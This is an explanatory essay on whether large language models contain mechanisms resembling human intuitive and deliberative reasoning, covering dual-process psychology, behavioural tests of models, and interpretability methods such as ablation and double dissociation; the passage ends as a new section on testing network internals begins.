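# Testing whether a neural network contains intuitive and deliberative reasoning mechanisms

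## What are intuition and deliberation, and why look inside a network for them?

Dual-process theories in psychology explain human reasoning by two kinds of processing. Intuitive processing is fast and automatic and makes little demand on working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. Deliberative processing is slow, effortful and step-by-step, and it depends on working memory. Many authors call these two kinds System 1 and System 2, or Type 1 and Type 2. For example, a practised reader takes in a road sign intuitively, but nearly everyone has to deliberate to work out how many days lie between 9 March and 2 May.

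Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make some of the mistakes that psychologists attribute to intuition. They also solve problems that seem to require deliberation in people. So researchers have begun to ask whether anything inside such a network plays either role, and how they could tell. This question is about what the parts of a network do. The experiments on reasoning don't settle the separate question of whether a network has conscious experience.

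### Two problems with a tempting wrong answer

The bat-and-ball problem comes from the cognitive reflection test, a set of three questions that Shane Frederick published in 2005. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much is the ball?

Many people think of "10 cents" before they have tried to work anything out. The total, $1.10, splits easily into $1.00 and 10 cents, so subtracting a dollar seems to be all the problem requires. But this treats "a dollar more than the ball" as if it meant "a dollar". If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. If *x* is the price of the ball in dollars, the bat costs *x* + 1.00 and the two together cost 2*x* + 1.00. Setting that equal to 1.10 gives *x* = 0.05, so the ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05.

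The problem is useful to psychologists because people who go with their first impression give the same wrong answer, 10 cents. Guesses and algebra mistakes would produce many different prices, so an experimenter can distinguish the intuitive error from other errors.

Logic problems can mislead people in a similar way. *In two minds* (Evans, 2003) gives an example about cigarettes. It is a syllogism, an argument with two premises and a conclusion. The premises are that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. The conclusion is that some addictive things are not cigarettes. This argument is invalid, but it is easy to accept because its conclusion is plainly true. An argument is valid only if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. If the only addictive things were expensive tobacco cigarettes, and inexpensive herbal cigarettes also existed,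 both premises would be true. But every addictive thing would be a cigarette, so the conclusion would be false. The premises do imply that some cigarettes are not addictive, which most people would reject on sight.

Experimenters measure this by giving participants syllogisms that cover all four combinations of valid or invalid arguments with believable or unbelievable conclusions. The instructions tell participants to judge only whether the conclusion must follow. *Dual-Processing Accounts of Reasoning, Judgment, and Social Cognition* (Evans, 2008) summarises a result that psychologists have replicated many times. People accept valid conclusions more often than invalid ones, but they also accept believable conclusions much more often than unbelievable ones, and believability sways them most when the argument is invalid. In the original experiments of 1983, participants accepted 80% of believable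 conclusions and 33% of unbelievable ones, compared with 73% of valid conclusions and 41% of invalid ones. The influence of believability on judgements of validity is called the content effect, or belief bias.

### From a card puzzle to *Thinking, Fast and Slow*

The theory grew out of a different puzzle, Peter Wason's selection task. Participants see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show, say, A, D, 3 and 7. Participants must choose which cards to turn over to find out whether this rule is true: if a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other. The answer is A and 7, because only an A paired with a number other than 3 could break the rule. Turning over the 3 is pointless, since the rule permits any letter behind it. Only 10–20% of people get this right, by Evans's account, and typical choices are A alone or A and 3.

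People seem to pick whichever cards the rule mentions, a habit that psychologists call matching bias, although their choices can look like attempts to confirm the rule. When the rule is changed to "if there is an A on one side, there is *not* a 3 on the other", people still choose A and 3, which are now the correct cards.

Wason and Evans (1975) looked at the reasons participants gave for these choices. The participants talked about proving the rule true or false, as instructed, and showed no awareness of matching. Wason and Evans concluded that the conscious reasoning rationalised choices that had unconscious causes. According to Evans, the title of that paper was the first use of the term "dual processes" in this field.

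Steven Sloman gave the idea a more computational form in 1996 by distinguishing an associative system, which relies on similarity and on what has occurred together in the past, from a rule-based system that operates on symbols. Keith Stanovich introduced the neutral labels System 1 and System 2 in 1999 to group many such theories. Daniel Kahneman, who had used the distinction with Frederick to explain errors in judging probabilities, popularized it in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011).

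These theorists disagree about how intuition and deliberation interact. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, agree with Kahneman that intuition supplies a default answer and that deliberation may then intervene or let the default stand. They call such theories default-interventionist. Sloman's theory is parallel-competitive, meaning that intuition and deliberation run at the same time, each produces an answer, and the mind has to resolve any conflict between them. Someone who says the ball costs 10 cents may never have begun the algebra on Kahneman's account, whereas Sloman's implies that they had begun it but the intuitive answer prevailed. In a network, intervention would show up as an early answer that later processing sometimes replaces, and competition as two answers present at the same time.

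Part of the evidence for either account comes from experiments that interfere with deliberation. Evans reports that severe time pressure shifts people from logic towards belief. *Dual Processing in Reasoning* describes an experiment in which a secondary task tied up participants' executive resources while they reasoned. The task hurt their performance when the believability of a conclusion conflicted with its validity, but not when belief pointed to the right answer. That pattern makes sense if overriding a belief-based answer takes much more effort than producing one.

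Evans and Stanovich are strict about what defines the distinction, and their strictness matters later. They keep only two marks of deliberation: it requires working memory, and it involves "cognitive decoupling", roughly the ability to reason from a supposition while keeping it apart from what one believes. Slowness, seriality and consciousness are typical companions that can come apart from it. They list it as a fallacy that intuition is always behind errors and deliberation always behind correct answers, and another that a fast answer must be an intuitive one. Someone who has met the bat-and-ball problem five times will say "5 cents" instantly. They also think of intuition as a loose collection of many autonomous processes, so "System 1" is a misleading singular. (Other psychologists doubt that there are two kinds at all, and argue that one kind of process explains the same data.)

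### What a transformer does with a question

Nearly all large language models are transformers, and researchers who experiment on them constantly refer to a few of their parts. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is typically thousands long, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen.

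Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward block. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. At the last word of the bat-and-ball problem, for instance, a head can bring in information from the position of "$1.10". The feed-forward block then transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither of them overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it to what is already there, so that if *h* is the vector at one position, a layer does roughly this:

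*h* → *h* + attention(*h*, earlier positions), and then *h* → *h* + feed-forward(*h*).

The running sum is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so what an early layer adds can remain available to a much later one. The network's activations are the numbers it computes internally for a particular input.

After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One run from input to probabilities is called a forward pass. To produce a sentence, the software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs another forward pass on the longer text.

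The number of layers is fixed, so the model computes each next token in the same number of sequential steps, whether the question is 2 + 2 or the bat-and-ball problem. A result that emerges only in the top layers can return to the bottom layers only as a token that the model has written. In chain of thought, a language model writes out reasoning steps as text before its answer. Each written step adds forward passes and stores an intermediate result that later passes can use.

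Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, argued from this architecture that a language model appears to be a System 1 thinker, because it produces each word in one automatic pass through its layers. The growing text may serve as an external short-term memory, like a notepad for a person doing sums. They also wrote that models of the time had no built-in means of deliberating internally, so an intuitive-looking error could only come from a System-1-like process. They inferred this last claim from the architecture and did not look inside the models to test it. Several dozen layers in sequence might leave room for a few steps of reasoning within a single pass.

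### Language models on the psychologists' tests

Hagendorff and colleagues tested behaviour. Earlier work had given a single model, GPT-3, the three original questions of the cognitive reflection test, word for word. Three questions are too few for real statistics, and both the questions and their solutions had probably been in the training data, so Hagendorff and colleagues wrote 50 new questions of each type. One, for example, replaces the bat and ball with a potato and a camera that together cost $1.40, with the potato costing $1 more than the camera. The other two types imitate Frederick's questions about machines that make widgets and lily pads that double in area every day. They gave all 150 tasks to OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4. They also gave samples of the tasks to 500 people, and excluded 45 who said they had used a language model or other outside help.

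The earliest and smallest models mostly gave answers that didn't address the problem (one was "a lot"). As the models grew, the specific intuitive errors appeared, and in the larger versions of GPT-3 they made up 70–90% of answers, well above the human rate. These errors almost disappeared in later models.

| Who answered | Correct | Intuitive but wrong | Answers with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
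| People | 38% | 55% | one person |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 0% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003, with a prompt to use algebra | 28% | 29% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 97% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 85% |
| ChatGPT-4, with an instruction to give only the shortest answer | 88% | 10% | 0% |

The algebra prompt cut GPT-3's intuitive errors from 80% to 29%, but other wrong answers, many of them due to bad algebra, rose from 15% to 43%. Results from newer models are evidence against treating written steps as a model's deliberation and everything else as intuition. When told not to write out any steps, ChatGPT-4 still got 88% right (last row), and ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy did not change significantly. Hagendorff and colleagues describe the newer models as having a well-developed intuition.

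They then tried to induce such an intuition in GPT-3 by putting solved examples of the same type before each question. Two examples raised its accuracy from 2% to 92% on the widget problems, and seven raised it from 12% to 92% on the doubling problems. The bat-and-ball type needed about 30 examples to go from 0% to 78%. These gains are less impressive than they look because each type can be solved with a simple recipe. Repeating a duration given in the question solves a widget problem, subtracting one from the total solves a doubling problem, and even the bat-and-ball type only requires subtracting the stated difference from the total and halving the rest.

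Content effects are harder to explain as the result of following a recipe, because the experimenter can hold the logic fixed and change only the subject matter. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues did this for three tasks in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022). They wrote new problems to avoid contamination from training data, and gave the same problems to people, Chinchilla, three versions of PaLM 2, and GPT-3.5.

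In the easiest task, the participant completes a sentence such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then..." by choosing between the statement that follows logically and one that is true in the real world. People and models did well on this task, and content had no detectable effect on their accuracy. On the syllogisms, people and every model were significantly more accurate when the conclusion was both valid and believable, or neither. For people, GPT-3.5 and two of the PaLM models, the size of the content effect also depended on whether the conclusion was believable, as in the older literature. Chinchilla and the medium-sized PaLM 2 did not show this pattern and tended to answer based on content regardless of the logic.

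The hardest task was Wason's selection task, which here required choosing exactly two cards. Earlier work had found that people do far better when the rule is a familiar social one, such as a minimum age for drinking beer. Lampinen and colleagues found that people and three of the models did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones, while the other two models showed a marginal advantage. Their human participants did no better than chance overall. Only the slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on a problem, beat chance, and only with realistic rules.

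The models resembled people in more than accuracy. The researchers measured a model's confidence as the gap in (log-)probability between its top answer and its runner-up. In the first two tasks, models were less confident on the problems that people took longer to answer, even after accounting for content and correctness. A forward pass takes as many steps for an easy problem as for a hard one, so low confidence can't mean that the model spent longer on the problem. Models and people erred differently on the selection task. People tended to choose the cards that the rule mentions, while models made fewer errors of that sort and more often chose a card to which the rule doesn't apply.

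These models are all old now, and ChatGPT-4 had already left little room for improvement on the cognitive reflection tasks. In more recent models, users can turn reasoning effort up or down, which allows a more direct experiment. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) had agents shop in a simulated online grocery. They used a larger and a smaller model from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (the larger ones were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6), and ran each with either no reasoning or high reasoning. Some agents saw a preselected default, which nudging researchers classify as working on automatic processing. Others saw a social-influence cue, which is classified as working on reflection. A control group saw neither. In total, 3,600 agents made 21,600 choices.

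Both the default and the social cue swayed the models. More reasoning weakened the effect of the default, mainly in the larger models, as a dual-process theorist would expect. But it strengthened the effect of the social cue, mainly in the smaller models. So on this evidence, more reasoning changes what sways a model and doesn't simply make it harder to sway. Halimeh and colleagues claim only a likeness in behaviour. Their caution seems right, because the division of nudges into automatic and reflective comes from research on people, and the experiment can't show that a matching division exists inside the models.

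### Why the answers leave the mechanism open

Correct answers are weak evidence of deliberation, because a model may have already seen the item or many others built on the same template. Rewording the items only partly solves this problem when the same method works for all 50 variants. Psychologists face the same difficulty with people who have taken the test before. Correct answers given without written reasoning are also weak evidence of intuition. The 88% of tasks that ChatGPT-4 solves this way could reflect either "well-developed intuition" or layers that work through the algebra in sequence during the forward passes that produce the answer.

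Errors are no better as evidence. Suppose two simple machines judge the four types of syllogism, using invented numbers. The first only adds up a score. It starts at 0.8, adds 1 if the argument is valid and subtracts 1 if not, adds 1.5 if the conclusion is believable and subtracts 1.5 if not, and converts the total *s* into a probability of acceptance with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). The second has two processes and a switch between them. By default it judges by believability, accepting 96% of believable conclusions and 27% of unbelievable ones. But on 18% of the believable items and 42% of the unbelievable ones, a logical procedure that is always right takes over.

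| Syllogism | Accepted by the single score | Accepted by two processes and a switch |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 96.4% | 96.7% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 57.4% | 57.7% |
| Invalid, believable | 78.6% | 78.7% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 15.4% | 15.7% |

Both machines show the classic human pattern of an effect of logic, an effect of belief, and a larger effect of belief on invalid arguments. No experiment of realistic size would tell them apart by their acceptance rates, even though one is a small default-interventionist system and the other has no second process and nothing that could register a conflict. Such a match is easy to arrange with so few data points and several adjustable numbers. More conditions, or measures such as confidence, would rule out some explanations, but we would still be observing the machines only from outside. The difference is obvious inside them, because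 the machine with the switch has a logical procedure that could be removed to leave pure belief, and the machine with the single score has no such procedure.

The problem also affects arguments that models and people work differently. In *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure*, Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2026) built networks of word associations as a stand-in for System 1 and networks of definitions and categories as a stand-in for System 2. In the human data, gender bias was lower in the System 2 networks. In data from two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the relation was inconsistent, and they infer that the models regulate bias by fundamentally different mechanisms. But the data are words that the models produced when prompted, which are no better evidence for different mechanisms than for similar ones, though the conclusion may well be correct.

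Psychologists can learn something about intuition and deliberation in people by imposing a deadline or a memory load. The nearest equivalent in the studies above is an instruction to answer briefly, or a lower reasoning setting. Both change how much text the model writes but reveal nothing about the computation within each pass. However, researchers with access to a network's weights can record every activation, change the ones they choose, and run the same question again, which no one can do with a living brain.

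Content effects and the selection task were a large part of why psychologists proposed two systems, but Lampinen and colleagues found that "a unitary system", a single transformer, mirrored the dual behaviour. It was biased on some problems and consistent on others. On the puddles-and-seas task, a few worked examples took Chinchilla from heavy bias to near-perfect answers. Others in machine learning had argued that a neural network supplies only System 1, and that engineers would have to add a symbolic reasoner to get System 2. Lampinen and colleagues thought the added reasoner might be unnecessary, because a model might have learned a context-dependent control mechanism that arbitrates between an intuitive answer and a logical one. This mechanism could be much more entangled with the rest of the network than classic dual-system theories suggest. They had measured only answers and probabilities,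 so this was a conjecture, and they proposed looking for mechanistic evidence of the arbitration inside a language model.

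## What would count as finding such a mechanism?

Looking inside a model is of little use unless researchers know what they are looking for, and they still disagree about whether language models are intuitive or deliberative. Sun (2024), in *Roles of LLMs in the Overall Mental Architecture*, argues that language models correspond to human intuition and instinct, and that capturing the rest of the mind also requires explicit, symbolic processes. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a manual for engineers, calls the same models "quintessential System 2 machines" because they write one token at a time. He uses "System 1" only for networks that reach a decision in one pass or a few. According to the University of Michigan, its researcher Chandra Sripada sees both kinds of processing in a single model, one automatic and the other an "in-context" kind that detects patterns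 hidden in the prompt.

Sun starts from the idea that intuition is associative and statistical, Roitman from the idea that deliberation is slow and serial, and each finds the feature he started from. They don't disagree about how transformers work, so the first step is to decide which features matter.

### Defining features and typical companions

Evans and Stanovich define deliberation by working memory and cognitive decoupling, and intuition by autonomy. An intuitive process runs whenever its trigger appears, without controlled attention. Inborn modules, conditioned responses and rules practised until they become automatic all count as intuitive. Deliberation is more unified because it always uses the same general-purpose working memory.

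The typical correlates, such as speed, would mostly be useless inside a network. Speed can't separate two processes within a forward pass, since every token goes through the same number of layers. The defining features are easier to apply, but they need adapting. Every layer of a transformer runs on every token whatever the prompt asks for, so in one sense all of its processing is autonomous. A more informative test of autonomy is whether a particular contribution to the answer, such as a bias towards believable conclusions, appears even when the instructions make it irrelevant. To test for working memory, an experimenter can check whether the model computes an intermediate result, stores it, and answers differently when the experimenter alters it. To test for cognitive decoupling, the experimenter can check whether a model that reasons from "suppose all whales are fish" keeps its own information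 about whales intact.

Evans and Stanovich also separate types of processing from modes. A person can deliberate carefully, casually, or anywhere in between, and these degrees are modes within deliberation. Some critics had taken such a continuum as evidence against two types, but Evans and Stanovich reject that inference. Similarly, if a current model's accuracy rises smoothly as a user turns up its reasoning setting, the model may just be doing more of one kind of processing, and we can't tell from this rise whether it has another kind.

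### The critics and the replies

Many psychologists think the distinction between intuitive and deliberative systems is itself poorly defined. Keren and Schul (2009), in *Two Is Not Always Better Than One*, questioned both the coherence of two-system theories and the evidence for them. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer (2011), in *Intuitive and Deliberate Judgments Are Based on Common Principles*, summarise the objections. Features like speed and effort come in degrees. They also don't line up with each other. If six yes-or-no features aligned perfectly, only two of the 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations would occur. The supposed systems also fail the requirement of isolability, which is that each can operate independently of the other.

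Evans and Stanovich answer that no theorist they know of ever claimed perfect alignment, and that two types need only one property that is both necessary and sufficient. Isolability matters more here because ablation, which means removing or neutralising a component, tests it directly. In a default-interventionist theory, intuition can run alone, but deliberation often starts from an answer that intuition has supplied. Removing the deliberative part of such a system should therefore leave intuition working, while removing the intuitive part might disable both, so this asymmetry would not refute the theory.

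Kruglanski and Gigerenzer instead propose a single kind of process. They argue that people make all judgements by applying rules of the form "if these cues, then this judgement", and that people can apply the same rule intuitively or deliberately. Someone who has heard of only one of two tennis players may just feel that the familiar one will win. The same person could also deliberately follow the rule "bet on the name you recognise", which has predicted men's matches at Wimbledon at least as well as the official rankings. Which rule a person applies depends on the task, on memory, on how well the rule seems to suit the situation, and on how much time and attention the person can spare. A person with little time or attention can apply only the easy rules.

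Evans and Stanovich reply that two distinct mechanisms can both follow rules, so finding that all reasoning follows rules doesn't show how many mechanisms there are. This seems right, and it also answers the argument that a transformer can't contain two processes because all of it is matrix multiplication.

More importantly, they concede that the content effect alone shows that logic and belief both influence people's judgements, not that two processes are at work. Their case rests on what happens when an experimenter interferes with deliberation. In the 1983 experiments, validity raised acceptance by 32 points and believability raised it by 47. Someone who guessed would show neither effect, so if time pressure or a memory load merely made the task harder, both effects should shrink. Instead, the effect of logic shrinks while the effect of belief grows.

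A defender of the single-process view can still say that people under pressure fall back on easier rules. Evans and Stanovich think too much other evidence points to a difference in kind. Brain imaging shows different regions active when people answer by logic and when they answer by belief. More able reasoners suppress their beliefs only when told to reason logically. Participants can usually explain how they reached a right answer, but none, as far as Evans and Stanovich know, has ever named belief bias as the reason for a wrong one. This evidence is substantial, although a single system that selects between easy and hard rules could probably be stretched to fit most of it. *Only One?* (2013), a commentary on their article, even finds their default-interventionist model similar to the single-process model they oppose. The remaining dispute is whether easy and hard rules run on the same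 machinery, which is very difficult to observe in people and much easier in a network.

In *The Mythical Number Two*, Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) disputed that the features cluster, focusing on whether a process is intentional, controllable, conscious and efficient. One of their counterexamples, as described in the online essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, is the bat-and-ball problem. The first answer people think of, 10 cents, is uncontrollable, because no known manipulation makes them think of 8 or 13 cents instead. But it is also intentional, because it occurs only to someone who is trying to solve the problem. This textbook example of an intuition therefore combines a feature attributed to System 1 with one attributed to System 2.

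Pennycook and four colleagues (2018), including Evans and Stanovich, defended dual-process theory in the same journal. They wrote that the theory doesn't require the features to align and could rest on a single dichotomy. In their rejoinder, *The Insidious Number Two*, Melnikoff and Bargh objected that a defining feature can't make a theory if it correlates with nothing, because nothing can be predicted from it. They also quoted the defenders' papers, which continued to describe one process as fast and autonomous and the other as slow and demanding.

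Melnikoff and Bargh are right that a bare label predicts nothing, but "requires working memory" is a causal claim. It predicts that interfering with memory will damage one process and spare the other, whether or not either is fast, conscious or intentional. *Why It Matters* (2013), a commentary by Thompson, makes the claim more exact by adding that deliberation may start automatically but needs working memory to finish. In a network, then, whether a process depends on stored intermediate results matters more than what starts it.

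Wim De Neys, one of the five defenders, has since given up the traditional assumption that some answers are available only to deliberation, which he calls exclusivity in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (2023). The evidence against it comes from experiments in which participants answer first under a deadline and a memory load, then again after thinking for as long as they like. Most of those whose final answer is right also gave the right answer the first time. De Neys concludes that people have logical intuitions, probably because they have practised the relevant principles so often.

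Exclusivity also makes it hard to explain how anyone begins to deliberate. If intuition produces only "10 cents", nothing in the intuitive answer signals that it needs checking. De Neys proposes that intuition produces several answers of different strengths. When two of them are about equally strong, the person becomes uncertain and starts to deliberate. They stop once the uncertainty has fallen far enough. If he is right, a correct logical signal early in a network would be poor evidence of deliberation, and even a conflict between logic and belief could be a conflict between two intuitions. Better evidence would be a component that tracks how close the two intuitions are in strength and changes later processing accordingly.

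### How human-like does it have to be?

The vision scientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that we can describe an information-processing system at three levels. The goal, which he called the computational level, is what the system computes and why. The algorithm is the steps and representations it uses to do this, and the implementation is the physical machinery. For a syllogism, the goal is to accept a conclusion only if it must be true whenever the premises are. One algorithm draws overlapping circles, and another searches for a counterexample. Either could be carried out by neurons, by a computer chip, or with pencil and paper.

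Gawronski, Sherman and Trope (2014), in *Two of What?*, apply Marr's levels to dual-process theories. They assign an experiment to the computational level if it only establishes which inputs lead to which outputs, however many conditions it includes. By that standard, tests of whether models make the same mistakes as humans are also at the computational level.

A match at that level is too weak for our question, because the single-score machine and the machine with a switch gave nearly the same answers to syllogisms. Requiring the same implementation is too strict, because no transformer has neurons like a human's. That leaves the algorithm, which we can describe in more or less detail. Dual-process theories describe it fairly coarsely, as a default answer, something that may trigger an intervention, and a memory-dependent process that can replace the default. A network could share that organisation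 even if it represented the premises in a way that no person does.

Psychologists defined intuition and deliberation through experiments on people, so a "deliberative" mechanism that didn't resemble the human one at all should have another name. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins propose a reasonable standard of resemblance in *Explanatory Models in Neuroscience* (2021). They argue that to judge whether a network is a mechanistic model of a brain, researchers should map it onto the brain by the same principles they use to map one individual's brain onto another's. This standard doesn't require a perfect match, since no two brains match neuron for neuron. Cao and Yamins also expect hard tasks to have few workable solutions, which would make networks and brains somewhat more likely to converge on similar ones.

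Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf warn of the opposite mistake in *Anthropocentric Bias and the Possibility of Artificial Cognition* (2024). Researchers may overlook an incidental obstacle, such as an awkward prompt, that makes a competent model fail. They may also assume that a model isn't competent if it solves a problem differently from people, which Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism. This criticism is fair when someone infers that a model can't reason because it doesn't reason like us. It has less force here, because whether a network reasons well is a separate question from whether it contains anything like human deliberation. If a model solved every syllogism reliably by a method unlike ours, it would not be chauvinistic to report both that it was competent and that its method was not humanlike.

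Some people hope to avoid the comparison by arguing from the goal alone. Riedmiller (2025), in *Exploring the Computational Necessity of Dual Processes for Intelligence*, a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, asks whether any intelligent system must have two processes. She defines intelligence as the competence to carry out a strategy that offers the best accuracy for its cost, and to choose the strategy that suits the circumstances. Her example is a hungry shopper who wants the candy bar with the most calories from a shelf of 100. These are her own rough estimates:

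| Strategy | Time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Read every label | 5 minutes | 100% |
| Pick out ten likely bars and read their labels | 90 seconds | 80% |
| Go by the packaging | 20 seconds | 60% |
| Take the bar in the top left corner | 2 seconds | 50% |

Each strategy suits some shoppers, depending on how hungry and hurried they are. A shopper who could not carry out all of them would be less than fully intelligent. Riedmiller then argues that neural networks resemble System 1 and symbolic systems resemble System 2, and compares the two under limits on memory, time and data. Riedmiller concludes that language models must interact with a System 2 component to behave intelligently, and presents this as evidence that dual processes are computationally necessary.

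The shopper example shows that an intelligent system needs low-effort strategies as well as high-effort ones. It is much less clear that the system needs two processes, because a single procedure can produce each of these strategies: "Pick out the *k* most promising bars and read their labels if there is more than one." With *k* = 100 it is the first strategy in the table, with *k* = 10 the second, and with *k* = 1 the third.

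Treating neural networks as System 1 also raises a difficulty. Riedmiller sets hardware aside and compares systems by the functions they carry out. By that standard, a trained network might itself carry out an exact, step-by-step procedure, and one would have to look inside it to find out. Complexity theory limits what a fixed number of layers can do as problems grow, but this limit applies to a single forward pass, not to a model that can write out intermediate results and read them again.

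### Four hypotheses

A transformer could produce both intuitive-looking and deliberate-looking answers in at least four ways. Ablation and steering should have different effects depending on which one the model uses. In steering, an experimenter adds a chosen direction to the activations and observes how the answers change.

| Hypothesis | Expected under ablation | Expected under steering |
|---|---|---|
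| Two separate circuits | Without the logical circuit, answers follow belief alone; without the belief circuit, logic survives | Strengthening one circuit gives its answer more weight, while the other goes on computing its own |
| One circuit with two modes | Damage to the circuit harms both kinds of task; damage to whatever sets the mode leaves the model stuck in one | Little happens up to a threshold, and then many tasks change together |
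| One graded process | Damage harms tasks in order of difficulty, whatever their kind | Answers shift smoothly, with no threshold |
| Intuition within a forward pass, deliberation only in written text | No component turns out to be needed for deliberation in answers without written steps; cutting off the written steps removes it | Steering may change the first answer, or make the model start writing, but can't produce deliberation within one pass |

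Real models may combine these. For example, a model could have separate circuits for syllogisms and still depend on written text for long arithmetic. The view in the title of *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, that deliberation is ordinary intuitive processing plus a memory for its results, would fit either of two rows. A transformer might keep those results in its activations and process them in a second mode, or keep them in the text.

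The graded hypothesis has a counterpart in brain research. Evans and Stanovich report an argument by the neuroscientist Matthew Lieberman, who associates deliberation with conscious thought. He suggested that if conscious reasoning used the same mechanism to a greater degree, the same brain regions might become more active when people reason consciously. Imaging studies instead found activity in different regions. The equivalent test in a network would be whether harder problems produce larger activations in the same components or use different components.

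A model with two circuits may also have a separate switch that selects between them. A model that had lost only the switch would follow belief by default, but should reason correctly again if an experimenter activated the logical circuit directly. This intervention would not help a model that had lost the logical procedure itself. Stanovich makes a similar distinction in people between the ability to sustain deliberation and the higher-level disposition to begin it.

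Ablation can remove a source of influence without showing whether that source was a separate process, as the two invented syllogism machines illustrate. Deleting the logical procedure from the machine with a switch leaves it accepting 96% of believable conclusions and 27% of unbelievable ones, regardless of validity. But the single-score machine also has a term for validity, worth plus or minus 1, and setting that term to zero leaves it accepting 91% and 33%, again regardless of validity. Both machines stop responding to validity, though only the machine with a switch had two processes. This is another form of the concession by Evans and Stanovich discussed earlier.

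Internal states on individual problems provide evidence that answers alone can't. Both machines accept valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions about 57% of the time. The single-score machine has an internal acceptance probability of 57% on every such problem. The machine with a switch is certain to accept 42% of them, where the logical procedure has taken over, and has an acceptance probability of 27% on the rest. A histogram of these probabilities would show one peak for the first machine and two for the second. Real activations are noisier, and their clusters can reflect irrelevant differences between problems.

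### Double dissociations, and what can imitate them

Neuropsychologists' standard evidence for separate mechanisms is a dissociation, in which damage to one component harms performance on one kind of task but spares another. In a double dissociation, damage to a second component does the reverse. Suppose a model performs an intuitive task, answering questions about familiar facts, and a deliberative task, judging whether syllogisms made of nonsense words are valid. Guessing gives 50% on both. All the numbers in this example are invented.

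| Model | Familiar facts | Nonsense syllogisms |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 95% | 85% |
| Without component A | 60% | 83% |
| Without component B | 93% | 55% |

The double pattern is valuable because it rules out the simplest alternative, that both tasks draw on a single resource, *R*, and accuracy on each task never falls when *R* rises. Under that alternative, removing A must leave less of *R* than removing B, because the model does worse on facts without A (60%) than without B (93%). The model should then do no better on syllogisms without A than without B, but it scores 83% without A and 55% without B. A single resource of this kind therefore can't explain the results, even if one task is harder than the other.

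A single dissociation rules out much less. Suppose an intact model has 100 units of one resource, and easy problems need 40 units for perfect accuracy while hard ones need 90. With too few units, accuracy falls in proportion towards the 50% expected from guessing. The intact model solves everything. Removing any 50 units leaves it able to solve every easy problem, but lowers its accuracy on hard ones to 50% + 50% × 50/90, or about 78%. If the hard problems are also the deliberative ones, the removed units will look like a mechanism for deliberation. This is the first explanation to consider when a study reports that removing part of a model harms only deliberate tasks, including Anthropic's ablation of the J-space, a set of internal representations that seem ready to be put into words.

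An experimenter can guard against this by including intuitive tasks that are just as hard, such as recalling obscure facts, and by removing randomly chosen components of the same size for comparison. The tasks should also start at similar accuracy and below 100%, since a perfect score can hide a loss of confidence. Problems that set logic against belief allow a further check, borrowed from the experiments on time pressure. General damage should weaken the effects of both logic and belief, so if an ablation weakens the effect of logic but strengthens that of belief, lack of capacity becomes a much less plausible explanation.

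Even a double dissociation doesn't establish two modules, as David Plaut showed in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995). He studied a network that he and Tim Shallice had built to read words aloud by way of their meanings. It had learned 40 words, half concrete and half abstract. Each meaning was a pattern of semantic features, and concrete words had many more features than abstract ones. The network had a direct pathway from letters to meaning, and a group of "clean-up" units that pulled a roughly correct meaning towards the exact meaning of a known word.

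When Plaut and Shallice damaged the direct pathway, the network read abstract words worse than concrete ones. Severe damage to the clean-up units had the opposite effect. Neuropsychologists had seen both patterns in patients. The network produced them without separate modules for concrete and abstract words, though one could easily have inferred such modules in the brain from the patients. Every word used both pathways, but concrete words, with their many features, got more help from the clean-up units, while abstract words depended more on the direct pathway.

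This is compatible with the argument about a single resource. Plaut's network had two things to damage, so the double dissociation correctly indicated more than one, but it would be a mistake to name them after the tasks. A transformer could mislead in the same way. Suppose that nonsense syllogisms depend heavily on attention heads that carry information between positions, that familiar facts depend heavily on feed-forward blocks, and that each task uses both. Ablating each component in turn could yield a double dissociation between "deliberation" and "intuition" in a model with no component devoted to either.

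Plaut also found that lesions of the same size in the same place had widely varying effects, depending on which connections were removed. He therefore warned against inferring too much from single patients. The risk is greater with a language model, because an experimenter can ablate thousands of components and keep the most striking pair. Suppose an experimenter tries 1,000 ablations and tests the model on 100 logic problems and 100 factual ones after each, and the model always has an 80% chance of solving any problem. By chance, it will score at least 11 points lower on logic than on facts after roughly 32 of the ablations, and at least 11 points lower on facts than on logic after roughly 32 others. One ablation from each group would together look like a double dissociation. To guard against this, the experimenter can choose the components using one set of problems and test them on another.

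## How are a network's internals tested?

Reading a network's activations shows what information is present at some point in the network. People can easily mistake this for evidence that the network uses the information, but showing whether it does requires changing the activations.

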